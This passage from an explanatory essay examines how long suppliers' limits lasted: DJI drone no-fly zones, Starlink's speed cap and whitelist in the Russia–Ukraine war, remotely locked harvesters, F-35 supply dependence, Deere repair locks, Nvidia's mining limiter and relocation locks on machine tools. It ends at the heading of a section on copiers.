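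Pilot sightings are also too rare to track drone activity. Pilots reported only 21 drones near Daytona Beach in about ten years, while ASSURE's receivers detected 335 drone flights in the airport's mapped zones within one year. The places where ASSURE detected the most flights did not predict where pilots would report drones.

The evidence favours blocking flights over warning pilots as a way to prevent mistakes, mainly because many pilots flew on after a warning and few entered zones they could not unlock. The benefit was limited to DJI's drones and the areas on DJI's map. It is unknown how many collisions or near misses the block prevented.

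### Holders who wanted the limit gone

A pilot who wants to enter a restricted zone can use another make of drone, unlock the zone under a false pretext or remove the limit from the firmware. *Unauthorized Drone Detection* (2022), a paper on finding drones by their signals, concludes that restrictions in a drone's software cannot fully protect a no-fly zone because people can alter them.

By the summer of 2017, roughly a year and a half after DJI introduced its revised system, hobbyists were sharing tools online that removed the height limits and no-fly zones, and at least one company was selling modifications. The news site Motherboard reported at the time that DJI was trying to close the gaps with new firmware. Owners had various motives, including irritation at being locked out of places where they could legally fly. Each successful modification was a class break, since anyone with the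 same model could install it.

Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from small commercial quadcopters, many of them made by DJI, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. DJI then added no-fly zones covering much of Iraq and Syria, as the technology news site *The Register* reported in April 2017. The fighters had good reason not to install the updated map. Where the zones did take effect, they would also have blocked Iraqi soldiers flying the same drones. It is unclear whether the zones grounded any of the group's drones. The Islamic State lost Mosul in July 2017 for other reasons.

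Ukraine ran into the same difficulty soon after Russia's invasion in 2022. Both armies used DJI's Mavic drones to find targets and drop grenades. In March Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked DJI to block the drones that Russian forces were flying. DJI replied that it could geofence the whole country if Ukraine formally asked, but that the zone, being based on location, would apply to Ukraine's DJI drones as well as Russia's and would miss drones that had not been updated. In April DJI suspended sales in both countries, but both armies kept obtaining its drones through intermediaries.

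Modified firmware circulated on both sides during the war. In July 2025 *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported a cyberattack on the Russian group that distributes one such package, known as 1001. It is hard to establish how many drones run it, because any total would have to come from the developers or the armies, and outsiders could check neither. Its organised distribution nonetheless goes well beyond a few skilled hobbyists sharing firmware among themselves.

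For soldiers, the no-fly zones were probably a smaller problem than the data DJI's drones broadcast, which an AeroScope receiver can use to locate the controller and therefore the pilot. That signal helped researchers map flights in Tampa, but near the front an enemy could use it to direct artillery. An army with a reason to remove the broadcast could remove the flight limits at the same time with little extra work.

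The geofence had one use against hostile pilots. Guards could transmit false satellite signals that made a site appear to be an airport, and a drone with its original firmware would not fly there. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation signals, complains that DJI's American update weakened this defence. It never worked on drones whose owners had removed the zones.

Many drones now used in the war never had a manufacturer's geofence. Soldiers and small workshops assemble attack drones from motors, frames, radios and flight controllers, often using open-source software, and Ukraine was making more than a million a year by 2024. Builders can add a geofence but have no reason to. Civilians can buy the same parts, so a smuggler or attacker with modest skills can build a drone without having to bypass DJI's firmware.

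## What can a supplier do when the device needs its network?

A pilot can remove the no-fly zones from a DJI drone and still fly it, but a Starlink terminal works only while SpaceX's satellites carry its traffic. The terminal is a flat antenna that one soldier can carry. SpaceX runs Starlink as an internet service from satellites in low orbit and has launched about 11,000 of them since 2019, according to ČT24's Czech news report *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*. SpaceX controls which terminals get service from its own computers, which the holder cannot reach, so modifying the terminal does not override the company's decision.

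A Starlink terminal identifies itself when it connects, and SpaceX needs to know its location to aim a beam at it. The company can therefore limit service by terminal, location or speed, which it can calculate from successive positions. It can change these limits within hours, without any action by the owners.

Changing a terminal's firmware can't create a satellite link, so the class breaks that removed the limits on DJI's drones have no direct equivalent here. The holder has to find another network or get SpaceX's computers to accept his terminal as legitimate, which is a form of picking. AI developers have similar control over models they serve from their own computers.

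### Service that stopped at the border

SpaceX donated thousands of Starlink terminals to Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022, and the Ukrainian army built its command system around them. According to *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink*, an explainer by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, Ukrainian forces began steering long-range air and sea drones over Starlink in 2023. SpaceX does not operate in Russia, so a drone lost its link when it crossed the border. Ukrainian units also reportedly lost service during their 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region.

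Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022 as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson then corrected himself, saying that coverage there had not been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. Many later accounts, including Meduza's, repeat the first version. The drones would have failed either way, but refusing to extend a service is a milder act than withdrawing it during an attack.

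*No connection* (2026), published by The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, cites a Reuters report that Musk ordered a Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region in autumn 2022 because he feared a Russian nuclear response. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The border limit has lasted. By August 2026 Ukraine had asked for American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. UNN's *SpaceX restricted Ukraine's access to satellite communications at the borders* (2026) reports that Ukraine still had no service there in mid-October. Ukraine has some of the world's most inventive drone engineers, so its request suggests that it had found no way around the limit. It nevertheless kept hitting Russian refineries with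 drones that navigate by other means.

### How Russian troops came to use it

Russian soldiers were using smuggled Starlink terminals as early as 2023. Volunteers bought them abroad and brought them in through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf, and people in third countries opened the accounts in their own names. The terminals worked in occupied Ukraine because SpaceX provided coverage there for Ukrainian troops and could not tell from a terminal's position which army was using it.

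Ukraine could have asked SpaceX to cut service along the front, but its own army would have suffered more. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said that this would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drone operations. The Insider estimates that Ukraine has about 200,000 terminals, only half of which arrived through official channels. Soldiers and volunteers had bought many of the rest, so nobody had a list that separated Ukrainian terminals from smuggled ones.

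*Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, describes how Russian forces began fitting satellite terminals to the Molniya, a cheap plywood and foam drone, in late 2025. The Molniya's usual range is about 30 km, but in January 2026 the satellite link let operators hunt moving trucks up to 100 km behind the front, and Ukrainian jammers did little to stop them. On 26 January another type of drone, the BM-35, circled over Kyiv for hours.

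The next day Russian drones killed at least five people on a passenger train in the Kharkiv region. The Insider calls the attack the formal pretext for Ukraine's campaign against Starlink drones. But the institute reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, thought the attackers had probably used radio links between drones, though Starlink was possible.

### A speed cap and a list

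The first of two limits SpaceX added at Ukraine's request was a speed cap. According to Meduza, a terminal in Ukraine reboots if it exceeds 90 km/h for two minutes. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* gives the threshold as roughly 75 to 90 km/h, which is just below the cruising speed of Russia's fixed-wing strike drones. A BM-35 flies at 150 to 200 km/h, so it would cover 5 to 7 km in two minutes, a small part of a flight to a highway 80 km behind the front.

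SpaceX's speed cap is about a twentieth of the limit in civilian GPS receivers, which have to work on trains and airliners everywhere. SpaceX could confine its cap to one country at war and exempt chosen users. Ukraine had already done something similar on its mobile networks. After Russian forces put SIM cards in attack drones, operators disabled cards that moved too fast.

The second limit was a whitelist. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) explains that Ukraine compiles the list of approved terminals and SpaceX blocks all others in the country at the network level. Soldiers register their terminals through the army's battlefield software. Civilians can register one terminal online, but an owner of several has to bring them to a government office, which makes it harder for an enemy to register terminals remotely.

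Sources date the start of the cut-off to either 1 February or 5 February 2026 because it came in stages. The speed cap was in place by 31 January, and the institute dates SpaceX's restriction of Russian use to 1 February. On 2 February Fedorov, by then the defence minister, announced the whitelist. Russian military bloggers reported on 4 February that frontline troops had lost service, and on 5 February Fedorov said that the first batch of registered terminals was working and the Russian ones were blocked.

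The army had not finished registering its terminals when the block began, so SpaceX also cut off some Ukrainian units. Staff updated the list only once a day, and Fedorov told soldiers to wait if their terminals had not come back online. Some soldiers had put off registering because they feared that the state would seize terminals they had paid for themselves. There is no public count of how many Ukrainian users lost service or for how long.

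### What the cut-off did at the front

Commentators on both sides described a disaster for Russia. Beskrestnov said that all Russian command had gone down and that assaults had stopped in many areas. The Russian war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control on parts of the front had fallen back to its 2022 level. Russia's defence ministry denied any effect. One of its generals claimed that only individual units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy, and pro-war bloggers ridiculed him.

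The figures cited for a collapse are weaker evidence than they seem. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week. But the daily average for January and February was about 180, so most of that fall was a return to normal after one exceptional day. Ukrainian troops also retook ground in the south, more than 200 square kilometres in under a week by one calculation and 49 by a more cautious one. NATO officials attributed the gain to the shutdown, but The Insider reports that Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, which may explain part of it.

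Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected inconvenience and inefficiency rather than a collapse of command, because Russian units still had radios and fibre-optic cable. She also attributes part of their trouble to Russia's own censor, which on 10 February began slowing Telegram, the messaging app many units used to share coordinates and drone video.

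The evidence of the cut-off's effect is strongest for the drones that prompted it. Rubikon, the Russian unit behind the highway attacks, stopped publishing videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines. It might have had other reasons, but Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniyas had disappeared from the Dnipropetrovsk region. Russian forces turned to other weapons, and a Ukrainian spokesman in the south reported fewer strikes by small drones and more by glide bombs. A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative.

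### Buying a place on the list

Russian forces responded by paying Ukrainians to register terminals. Within weeks, one Russian channel claimed to know of 200 cases in which this had worked. Ukraine's office for prisoners of war said that Russians were also blackmailing prisoners' families into registering terminals.

Ukrainian hackers exploited the demand by offering a fake registration service. They reported collecting almost $6,000 and the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals, and the defence ministry confirmed the operation. To get round a networked limit, a soldier has to give someone his terminal's details, whereas an owner can modify a DJI drone alone.

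The Security Service of Ukraine has announced a series of arrests:

- In May a deserter in Kyiv had accepted an offer of $100 to register a terminal and planned to recruit 20 more people, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Deserter who registered Starlink terminals for Russians detained in Kyiv* (2026).
- In July the service arrested a man in Dnipro who had used front men at post offices to register more than 1,000 terminals, as *Russian agent detained who verified over 1,000 Starlink terminals for Russia* relates.
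- In August it held a man accused of registering 27 terminals in the front-line city of Izium, according to Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026).
- In October it detained an 18-year-old who had tried to activate 148, according to 24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов* (2026).

At $100 each, 1,000 registrations would cost about $100,000, probably less than a team of engineers would charge to break the terminals' security. But a false registration works only until someone discovers it. The service said it had blocked every terminal the man in Dnipro had registered. Those terminals could have been in use for at most five months. The speed cap also applies to registered commercial terminals, so a false registration could restore a command post's internet connection more easily than a drone's.

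Khimich argues that a service civilians can freely buy cannot reliably keep out military users. He is right that some get past the whitelist, but terminals that used to work on arrival now require a bribe and an accomplice in Ukraine, who risks life in prison.

A whitelist also depends on a government that knows its own users and cooperates with the supplier. Starlink has no such arrangement with Iran, where it is unlicensed and dissidents use smuggled terminals to get round internet blackouts. The Trump administration reportedly smuggled in about 6,000 terminals in early 2026. In November the *Washington Post* reported that Iranian forces had used Starlink against American troops. Ya Libnan's *SpaceX denies Iran used Starlink against U.S. forces* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, reports the company's denial. The Pentagon said it had no record of the internal report the newspaper described,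 but did not directly address whether Iran had used the service. If the story is true, SpaceX would struggle to cut off Iranian forces without a list that separates them from the dissidents.

### Looking for another network

Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, sells satellite internet, but its satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up. A signal and its reply each have to travel up to the satellite and back down, which takes almost half a second in total. Starlink's satellites are about 550 km up, so the same trip takes less than a hundredth of a second. A drone flying at 150 km/h moves about 20 metres in half a second, so its pilot would be steering from old pictures. Soldiers also complained that the Gazprom dish was large, expensive and easy for the enemy to spot.

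Other Russian units laid cable or set up chains of radio relays, which takes more labour. Russia's long-term answer is Rassvet, its own satellite constellation in low orbit. In February 2026 its communications minister promised the first launch by the end of March, which would still leave Russia far from a working service. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) reports that by October Ukraine had identified 49 Russian and Belarusian firms working on the project, 23 of which faced no sanctions from Ukraine's allies.

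### The limit turned on Ukraine

Ukraine's army avoided the February speed cap by using Starshield, a military version of the service that SpaceX sells to the American government and runs on the same satellites. Only a few thousand of Ukraine's terminals had Starshield, but they included those that guided its faster drones.

In mid-October 2026 those terminals also began to lose their connection when moving fast. Accounts differ on the speed at which this happened. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) puts it at 160 km/h on 14 October and at 60 to 80 km/h the next day, before it rose again. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an official in Ukraine's defence ministry who said on 15 October that terminals worked in motion up to 160 km/h. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said that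 the same system worked at more than 180 km/h in EU countries, so the limit depended on location as well as speed.

Ukrainian officials said the limit disrupted strikes in occupied territory and slowed the interceptor drones that shoot down Shaheds. A Shahed flies at about 180 km/h, so an interceptor held to 160 km/h cannot catch it from behind. The restrictions ran from 13 to 24 October, according to a letter from Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons to Musk (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in that time. The letter gives no estimate of how many an unrestricted system would have stopped.

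The timing suggested that the limit was political, because Washington had been pressing Ukraine to stop its attacks on Russian refineries, which President Trump blamed for high fuel prices. But nobody has admitted to ordering the limit.

| Who | Account of the October limit |
|---|---|
| Musk, in public | The US military and ultimately the president decide on Starshield limits |
| Two American officials and one Western official, to Reuters | The order came from inside the White House |
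| People familiar with the matter, to CBS News | Musk decided, after talking to administration officials |
| Trump | "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | The Pentagon gave no directive; the terms of service let Starlink decide |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | The administration was not involved |

Most of these statements appear in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* and International Business Times UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026). The anonymous accounts may be less contradictory than they look, since the Pentagon could have received a message from the White House while Musk acted on what he believed the president wanted.

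Musk also accused Ukraine of breaking the rules by using commercial Starlink for offensive drone strikes, and said that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Beskrestnov replied, in *Ukraine is physically unable to use commercial Starlink for strikes* (2026), that the February cap already made such strikes impossible beyond short range. His reply does not rule out short-range or slower attacks. Musk describes commercial Starlink's terms as allowing only civilian or defensive use, but SpaceX cannot distinguish an attack from a defence by measuring speed and position.

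Higher-speed service returned on 24 October, and Zelensky reported new disruption on 12 November. SpaceX called his claim false, according to The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute because SpaceX holds the logs that would show which terminals lost service.

American politicians have also struggled to get answers. The Pentagon's inspector general declined a bipartisan request to investigate, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026). Representative Jim Himes, who is due to lead the House Intelligence Committee from January, threatened to withhold money for systems that the government does not fully control, but he may lack the votes, according to Mollman's *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite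 dispute* (2026). In late November Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that SpaceX's reply to his inquiry left key questions unanswered and gave the company until 4 January 2027 to produce documents, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026).

Ukraine's dependence on Starlink would have been risky even if nobody could pressure the supplier. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said service had dropped along the whole front.

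The supplier also loses money if customers leave. In a letter to the White House, members of Congress from Silicon Valley warned that foreign buyers should now conclude that American technology is unreliable (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). ČT24 reports that Ukraine has since tested its own guidance system and is working on satellites. Replacing Starlink would take years, and Ukraine needs SpaceX in the meantime.

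### Stolen harvesters

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol. CNN reported that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and drove some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away. When those who had them tried to use the combine harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely. The dealer's staff could also track the machines by GPS.

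A harvester can cut wheat without a network. Its maker or dealer can lock it with a command sent over a mobile connection, but this leaves them in a weaker position than SpaceX, because the command has to arrive in time and the thief, who has the machine, can then work on the lock as long as he likes. CNN's source, a Ukrainian businessman, said the thieves had already found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock. It is unknown whether they succeeded. The businessman expected the thieves to make some money from spare parts in any case.

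The story comes largely from this one source, but it is consistent with how such machines work. Farmers who legally own Deere equipment have fought its repair locks for years, and many of them took the report as evidence that the company could use the same power on them.

### Could the United States ground an ally's F-35s?

More than a dozen American allies fly or have ordered Lockheed Martin's F-35 stealth fighter. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and European politicians began to ask whether their F-35s contained a "kill switch". A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of defence electronics, told the newspaper *Bild* that this was more than a rumour, but gave no proof. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied it. Swiss and Belgian defence officials also said their countries could fly the aircraft without American consent.

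No public evidence has emerged of a switch that can stop an F-35 remotely, but it would take secret access to the aircraft's software to rule one out. The United States would not need one, because it can withhold three things that every operator uses:

- **Software.** American contractors write the updates, and the maintenance and logistics system depends on American support.
- **Mission data.** These files describe the radars and other signals that the aircraft may meet, so that it can recognise a threat. American laboratories prepare them with staff from partner countries.
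- **Parts.** Most operators draw on a shared pool that the United States manages.

An ally that lost all three could still fly its aircraft the next day. They would become less able to recognise new air defences as the data aged, and would stop flying one by one as parts ran out. How long that would take depends on the ally's stocks, which governments keep secret. Parts can run short even when supply has not been cut off. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that only about 55 per cent of the American F-35 fleet was fit to fly a mission, partly because of shortages of parts and repair capacity.

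The best-known test of such a cut-off began after the 1979 revolution, when the United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters. Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others for parts and smuggling in components. The same methods would probably work less well for the F-35, which relies far more on software and data. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, a Dutch defence minister, suggested that operators could "jailbreak" the F-35 like an iPhone, but he gave no details. Altering the software would not give them parts or fresh mission data.

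Buyers can reduce this dependence by negotiating before they sign. Israel secured the right to install its own systems in its F-35s and to do much of the maintenance itself. Most European buyers did not, and a few countries have reconsidered buying the jet. Portugal's defence minister cast doubt on a purchase in March 2025, citing American unpredictability, and Spain dropped the F-35 from its plans that August. No European company sells a stealth fighter, and Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s in October 2025 even though Trump wanted to take Greenland from it.

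## How long did firmware locks on tractors, graphics cards and machine tools last?

The dealer in Melitopol could lock the stolen harvesters only because they had a mobile connection. Most limits on machines that people buy need no connection. The maker writes the limit into the firmware and builds the hardware to run only the maker's firmware.

### How a firmware lock works

If a limit were just a line in a file, anyone who could edit the file could delete it. Makers prevent this with a digital signature, which depends on a pair of mathematically related keys. The steps are usually these:

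1. The maker keeps one key, the private key, secret and uses it to compute a signature for each firmware release. Changing a single bit of the firmware makes the signature invalid.
2. The maker puts the other key, the public key, in permanent memory on the device's main chip.
3. When the device starts, a small program in the chip uses the public key to check the signature. The chip will not run firmware that fails.
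4. Firmware that passes then tests some condition, such as whether a dealer's tool is connected, and withholds a function if the answer is no.

The public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so a person who takes a device apart does not learn how to sign his own firmware. But a valid signature proves only that the maker released the code. Flawed code passes the check, and so does an old release with a flaw the maker has since fixed, unless the device rejects old versions. Finding such a flaw can lead to a class break.

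### Tractors that only a dealer could repair

A modern tractor has electronic control units, small computers that run the engine, the transmission and other systems. When a sensor reports a fault, the tractor may lose power or stop. A replacement part may not work until software has "paired" it with the tractor. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, John Deere makes the only software that can do every electronic repair on its equipment, and gave the full version only to authorised dealers.

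Farmers mind the locks most at harvest, when they can lose part of a crop while waiting for a repair. Danny Kluthe, who raises pigs in Nebraska, told his state's legislature in March 2017 that a farmer whose machine breaks down at harvest usually has no time to wait for a dealer's employee. Vice's *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware* reported that other farmers were already installing firmware cracked by hackers in Eastern Europe and traded on paid, invitation-only forums.

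Deere added electronics to its machines model by model, so its locks have no single starting date, but hackers had defeated some of them by early 2017. There is no reliable count of the farmers who used cracked firmware. Other farmers avoided the locks by buying tractors too old to have them. A Deere built in 1980 sold for $43,500 in Minnesota in April 2019.

The best-known defeat came five years after the first reports. In August 2022, at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, an Australian hacker known as Sick Codes showed that he had taken full control of two models of the display used to operate Deere tractors. He ran a farm-themed version of the video game *Doom* on one. The work took him months of trial and error, according to Farm Equipment's *6 Things Dealers Need to Know About the Recent John Deere Display* (2022), though he thought someone could build a tool to make it easier.

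Sick Codes had presented flaws in tractor makers' software at the same convention a year earlier, and Deere and other companies had fixed some of them. Farmers and repair campaigners then complained, according to Fierce Sensors' *Sick Codes jailbreaks tractor at DefCon in right-to-repair move*, presumably because each fix could also close a way round the repair locks. He said he wanted to prove to farmers that they could take control of their own machines and to push manufacturers to improve their security.

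Deere replied that he had needed "invasive/persistent physical access" and that no customer's equipment, networks or data had been at risk. This answers the fear that a stranger might take over tractors through the internet, but it has little bearing on the repair lock, because farmers have physical access to their own tractors. It is unclear whether anyone turned the demonstration into something farmers could use.

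### A lock with the law behind it

American law has protected such locks since 1998. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and firmware is a copyrighted work. The act separately bans making or selling tools for getting around such measures. A farmer who broke the lock on his own tractor could therefore violate copyright law even if he gave no one a copy of the firmware.

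Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the first ban. The exemption for vehicles dates from 2015 and covers software that controls a "mechanized agricultural vehicle". Its terms, quoted in The Security Ledger's *Hobbled by DMCA, Farmers are jail breaking Tractors* (2017), let the authorised owner get past a lock when diagnosis, repair or lawful modification required it.

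Opinions differed on whether the exemption covered the firmware from the forums. *American farmers install Ukrainian firmware on their tractors* (2017), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes the practice as completely legal in the United States, though farmers lost their warranty. The Security Ledger considered it an open question whether owners could legally download software that somebody else had cracked. The Security Ledger's caution seems right, because the exemption never lifted the ban on supplying tools for breaking the locks.

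The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and since 2018 it has allowed owners to have someone else do the work. Farmers could legally break the lock, but few had the skill to do it, and anyone who sold them a ready-made tool took a legal risk. This probably helped keep the cracked firmware on closed forums.

Manufacturers argued that giving farmers dealers' tools would lead to illegal changes to safety and emissions controls. Critics thought the real reason was money, since by one reading of Deere's filings, repairs and servicing were three to six times as profitable as selling new equipment. *How John Deere Hijacked Copyright Law*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that companies like Deere have used software to tie customers to their dealers, so that buyers no longer fully own what they buy.

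### How the repair lock opened in 2026

Farmers got more from competition law than from hackers. Groups of them began suing Deere in 2022, alleging that it had monopolised repairs, and the FTC and two states sued in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Right To Repair*, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from filing the suit in the last days of the Biden administration. As chairman under Trump, he supported the settlement that the FTC and the states, by then five, announced on 8 July 2026.

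For ten years Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, "on fair and reasonable terms". These include software to read and clear fault codes, pair new parts and restart a machine after an emissions shutdown. Once more than half of Deere's American dealers have a new repair tool, farmers must be able to get it too. Most of this was due immediately, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*, but Deere has until 31 December 2026 to let owners reprogram a machine offline. If Deere breaks the terms, the court can extend them.

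Stempel reports in *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions* (2026) that Deere neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. The order needed a federal judge's approval to take effect. According to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, Deere had earlier called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repairs because its dealers carried them out. Deere still faces a separate case over its construction and forestry equipment. States have also passed their own repair laws, and Colorado was the first to pass one for farm equipment, in 2023.

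In April 2026 Deere also agreed to pay $99 million to farmers who had bought repairs from its dealers since January 2018. Lawyers for the farmers estimate that well over 200,000 are eligible, according to Victoria's *John Deere's $99 Million Repair Settlement Covers Owners Who Paid Deere Dealers*. That is less than $500 each on average, before legal fees. The payments cover overcharges for labour but not crops lost while farmers waited for repairs.

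Under the FTC settlement, Deere can keep its locks, continue signing its firmware and charge for the repair software by licence, subscription or purchase. Hackers knew how to defeat locks on Deere's machines throughout the nine years between the reports of cracked firmware and the settlement, but large numbers of farmers kept paying dealers to open the locks.

### Graphics cards that mined at half speed

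In early 2021 gamers struggled to find new graphics cards because cryptocurrency miners were buying them in bulk. Miners of Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, competed for payments from the network by repeating the same kind of calculation. Graphics cards were well suited to this work, and miners' income depended on their hash rate, the number of attempts per second.

Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics cards, announced that the software driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half (Wuebbling, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, 2021). It also launched a separate line of cards for miners, which could not drive a screen. Splitting the market this way can let a company charge gamers and miners different prices, so Nvidia stood to gain as well as gamers.

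An Nvidia spokesman said that owners could not get around the mining limit by replacing the driver, which runs on their own computers, because there was "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia undid much of the card's mining limit by mistake when it released a driver without the full limiter to developers and testers, as Smith reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021). The cards accepted the driver because it had a valid Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already copied it and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, industrial miners preferred Linux, and some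 of Nvidia's other checks still worked.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The firmware on these cards rejected drivers older than a set version, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, so older drivers without the limiter would not work on them. Nvidia did not add the limiter to cards it had already sold without it, and never applied it to the RTX 3090.

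This version lasted longer. NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, restored about 70 per cent of full mining speed in August 2021 and all of it on 7 May 2022. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that a Polish technology site confirmed the full unlock. It did not cover two newer models, but NiceHash soon restored those to 90 per cent of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

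In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, stole data and demanded that the company remove the limiter. The group also leaked two of Nvidia's old code-signing certificates, which other people then used to make malware look legitimate. As with Gemalto's SIM card keys, the weak point was the supplier's network.

The attackers had a strong financial reason to keep going. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an unlimited RTX 3060 earned its owner about $5 a day in profit. Halving the card's income would have cost the owner at least $2.50 a day, because the electricity bill would have stayed the same. If a company spent $1 million on an unlock and 100,000 cards used it, the cost would be $10 a card, which the recovered income would cover in at most four days. Owners only had to download a program, so unlocking each card took almost no work.

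Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, nearly 16 months after the second version of the limiter appeared. Miners who installed each unlock promptly could run the affected cards at about half speed for roughly three months, 70 per cent for nine and full speed for four, an average of about three-quarters of full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* notes that the full bypass took a year, but miners had recovered much of the lost income long before that.

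It is hard to tell how many cards the limiter saved for gamers. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, so the shortage was already easing when the full unlock came. Nvidia dropped the limiter from its driver in October 2022, when mining with the cards already lost money, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*.

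### Machine tools that stop when someone moves them

A five-axis machine tool moves its cutter in three directions and tilts the cutter or the workpiece in two more, so it can shape submarine propellers and missile parts as well as car parts. Governments license exports of the most precise models. A licence covers one buyer and one stated use, but the machine may work for decades and change hands several times.

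Japan learned from two scandals that its exported machines could be put to military use. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machines for milling submarine propellers, and described them falsely to get an export licence. About twenty years later, inspectors found a precision measuring machine made by another Japanese company, Mitutoyo, in Libya's nuclear weapons programme. It had reached Libya through Malaysia.

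Buyers of controlled Japanese machines now give written assurances to METI, Japan's trade ministry, about how they will use them. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024) reminds users that these commitments last until the machine wears out or is scrapped. But the assurances only work if people follow them, and a liquidator selling off a bankrupt factory may not know or care about them.

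Some makers therefore add a built-in limit. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, 2024) shows a caution label warning that the machine will not run after someone moves it or shakes it too hard. Owners who want to resell or export such a machine should contact the supplier first. DMG MORI, a large maker with factories in Japan and Germany, says it fits all its machines with GPS-based devices that detect relocation. According to its *Export Control*, the aim is to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy.

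Each time the machine moves, the lock lets the maker decide whether it can run again. An honest owner who changes premises calls the maker, which can check the new address before restoring the machine. The owner loses production in the meantime, and a false alarm would also stop production until the maker restored the machine.

It is unclear how often relocation locks have stopped diverted machine tools from working. Russian arms factories have kept obtaining foreign machine tools since 2022, many of them through China, but that alone does not show that anyone defeated a lock. Some of these tools came from makers that do not fit relocation locks. Other machines were in Russian plants before the war and never moved, so a relocation sensor would not have triggered.

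A relocation lock also cannot help if the maker ships the machine to the wrong place to begin with. Toshiba Machine supplied the Soviet Union directly, so its machines would have run normally with a lock fitted. The Mitutoyo machine that went on from Malaysia to Libya is closer to the case the makers had in mind. The best test of such a lock would be whether a machine moved to a weapons plant without its maker's approval still ran, but the plant has no reason to let outsiders see it.

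### Copiers that refuse banknotes

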